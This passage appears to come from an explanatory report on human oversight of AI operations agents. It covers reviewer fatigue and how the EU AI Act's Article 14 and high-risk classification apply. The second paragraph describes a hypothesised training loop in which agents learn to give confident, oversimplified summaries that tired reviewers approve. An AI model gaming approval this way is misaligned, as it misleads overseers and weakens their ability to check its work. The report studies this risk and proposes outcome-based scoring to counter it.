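In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that these problems reinforce each other and that "oversight degrades the overseer." Reviewing an agent takes attention, expertise and an understanding of what the agent is doing. Long-term use of AI weakens these abilities, and current products leave users to cope with long records and repeated approval requests. They see this as the same problem that Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

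Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could unintentionally reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder. There is some evidence for parts of the loop, such as people's preference for AI systems that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues have not demonstrated the whole loop in a deployed agent. A team can reduce the risk by scoring agents on what their changes did to the system rather than on how often reviewers approved them.

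One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for someone to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show how large or lasting the harm is. Their evidence for that includes the essay study and users' own reports of losing concentration, neither of which is conclusive.

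Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or can anchor people on the agent's view, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. In the checkout example, tools could have helped more than this reply suggests, because an automatic test order would have stopped the harmful rollback however tired the engineer was. But someone had to know that rollbacks needed that test, and better tools alone won't keep such knowledge in the team.

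A third objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that flexible systems will inevitably fail at times because users have conflicting needs. They also doubt that training on human ratings can replace oversight if the raters have stopped looking carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and clear limits within which an agent can act without a person's approval, to save people's attention for decisions that need it. Their other proposals come from research in several fields, and nobody has tested the whole set together on an operations team.

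### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard, override or reverse it, and intervene. They criticise governance frameworks, including the Act, for containing little about whether people can realistically do all this for every decision.

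Most operations agents will probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. The closest category is critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the categories. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, a system falls into this one only if it meets three conditions:

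- its intended use is as a safety component
- it helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- the organisation using it is one that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity"

The draft lists managing trouble tickets, optimising networks and predicting network load as uses that are not high-risk. It also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. But an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, because it directly protects people and the building. The online shop's agent meets none of the three conditions.

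Some operations agents are harder to classify. Under the draft, controlling or supervising a system that performs a safety function is itself a safety function, so an agent that manages the software behind those fire alarms might qualify. The law has changed since the Commission published the draft in May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or automation, but counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A telecoms company whose agent could cut off emergency calls should get legal advice before assuming that the draft's exemption for network optimisation applies.

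The July regulation also postponed Article 14. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, and it was delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

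High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that replaces its agent's language model every few months would need to find out whether a new model counts as a significant change.
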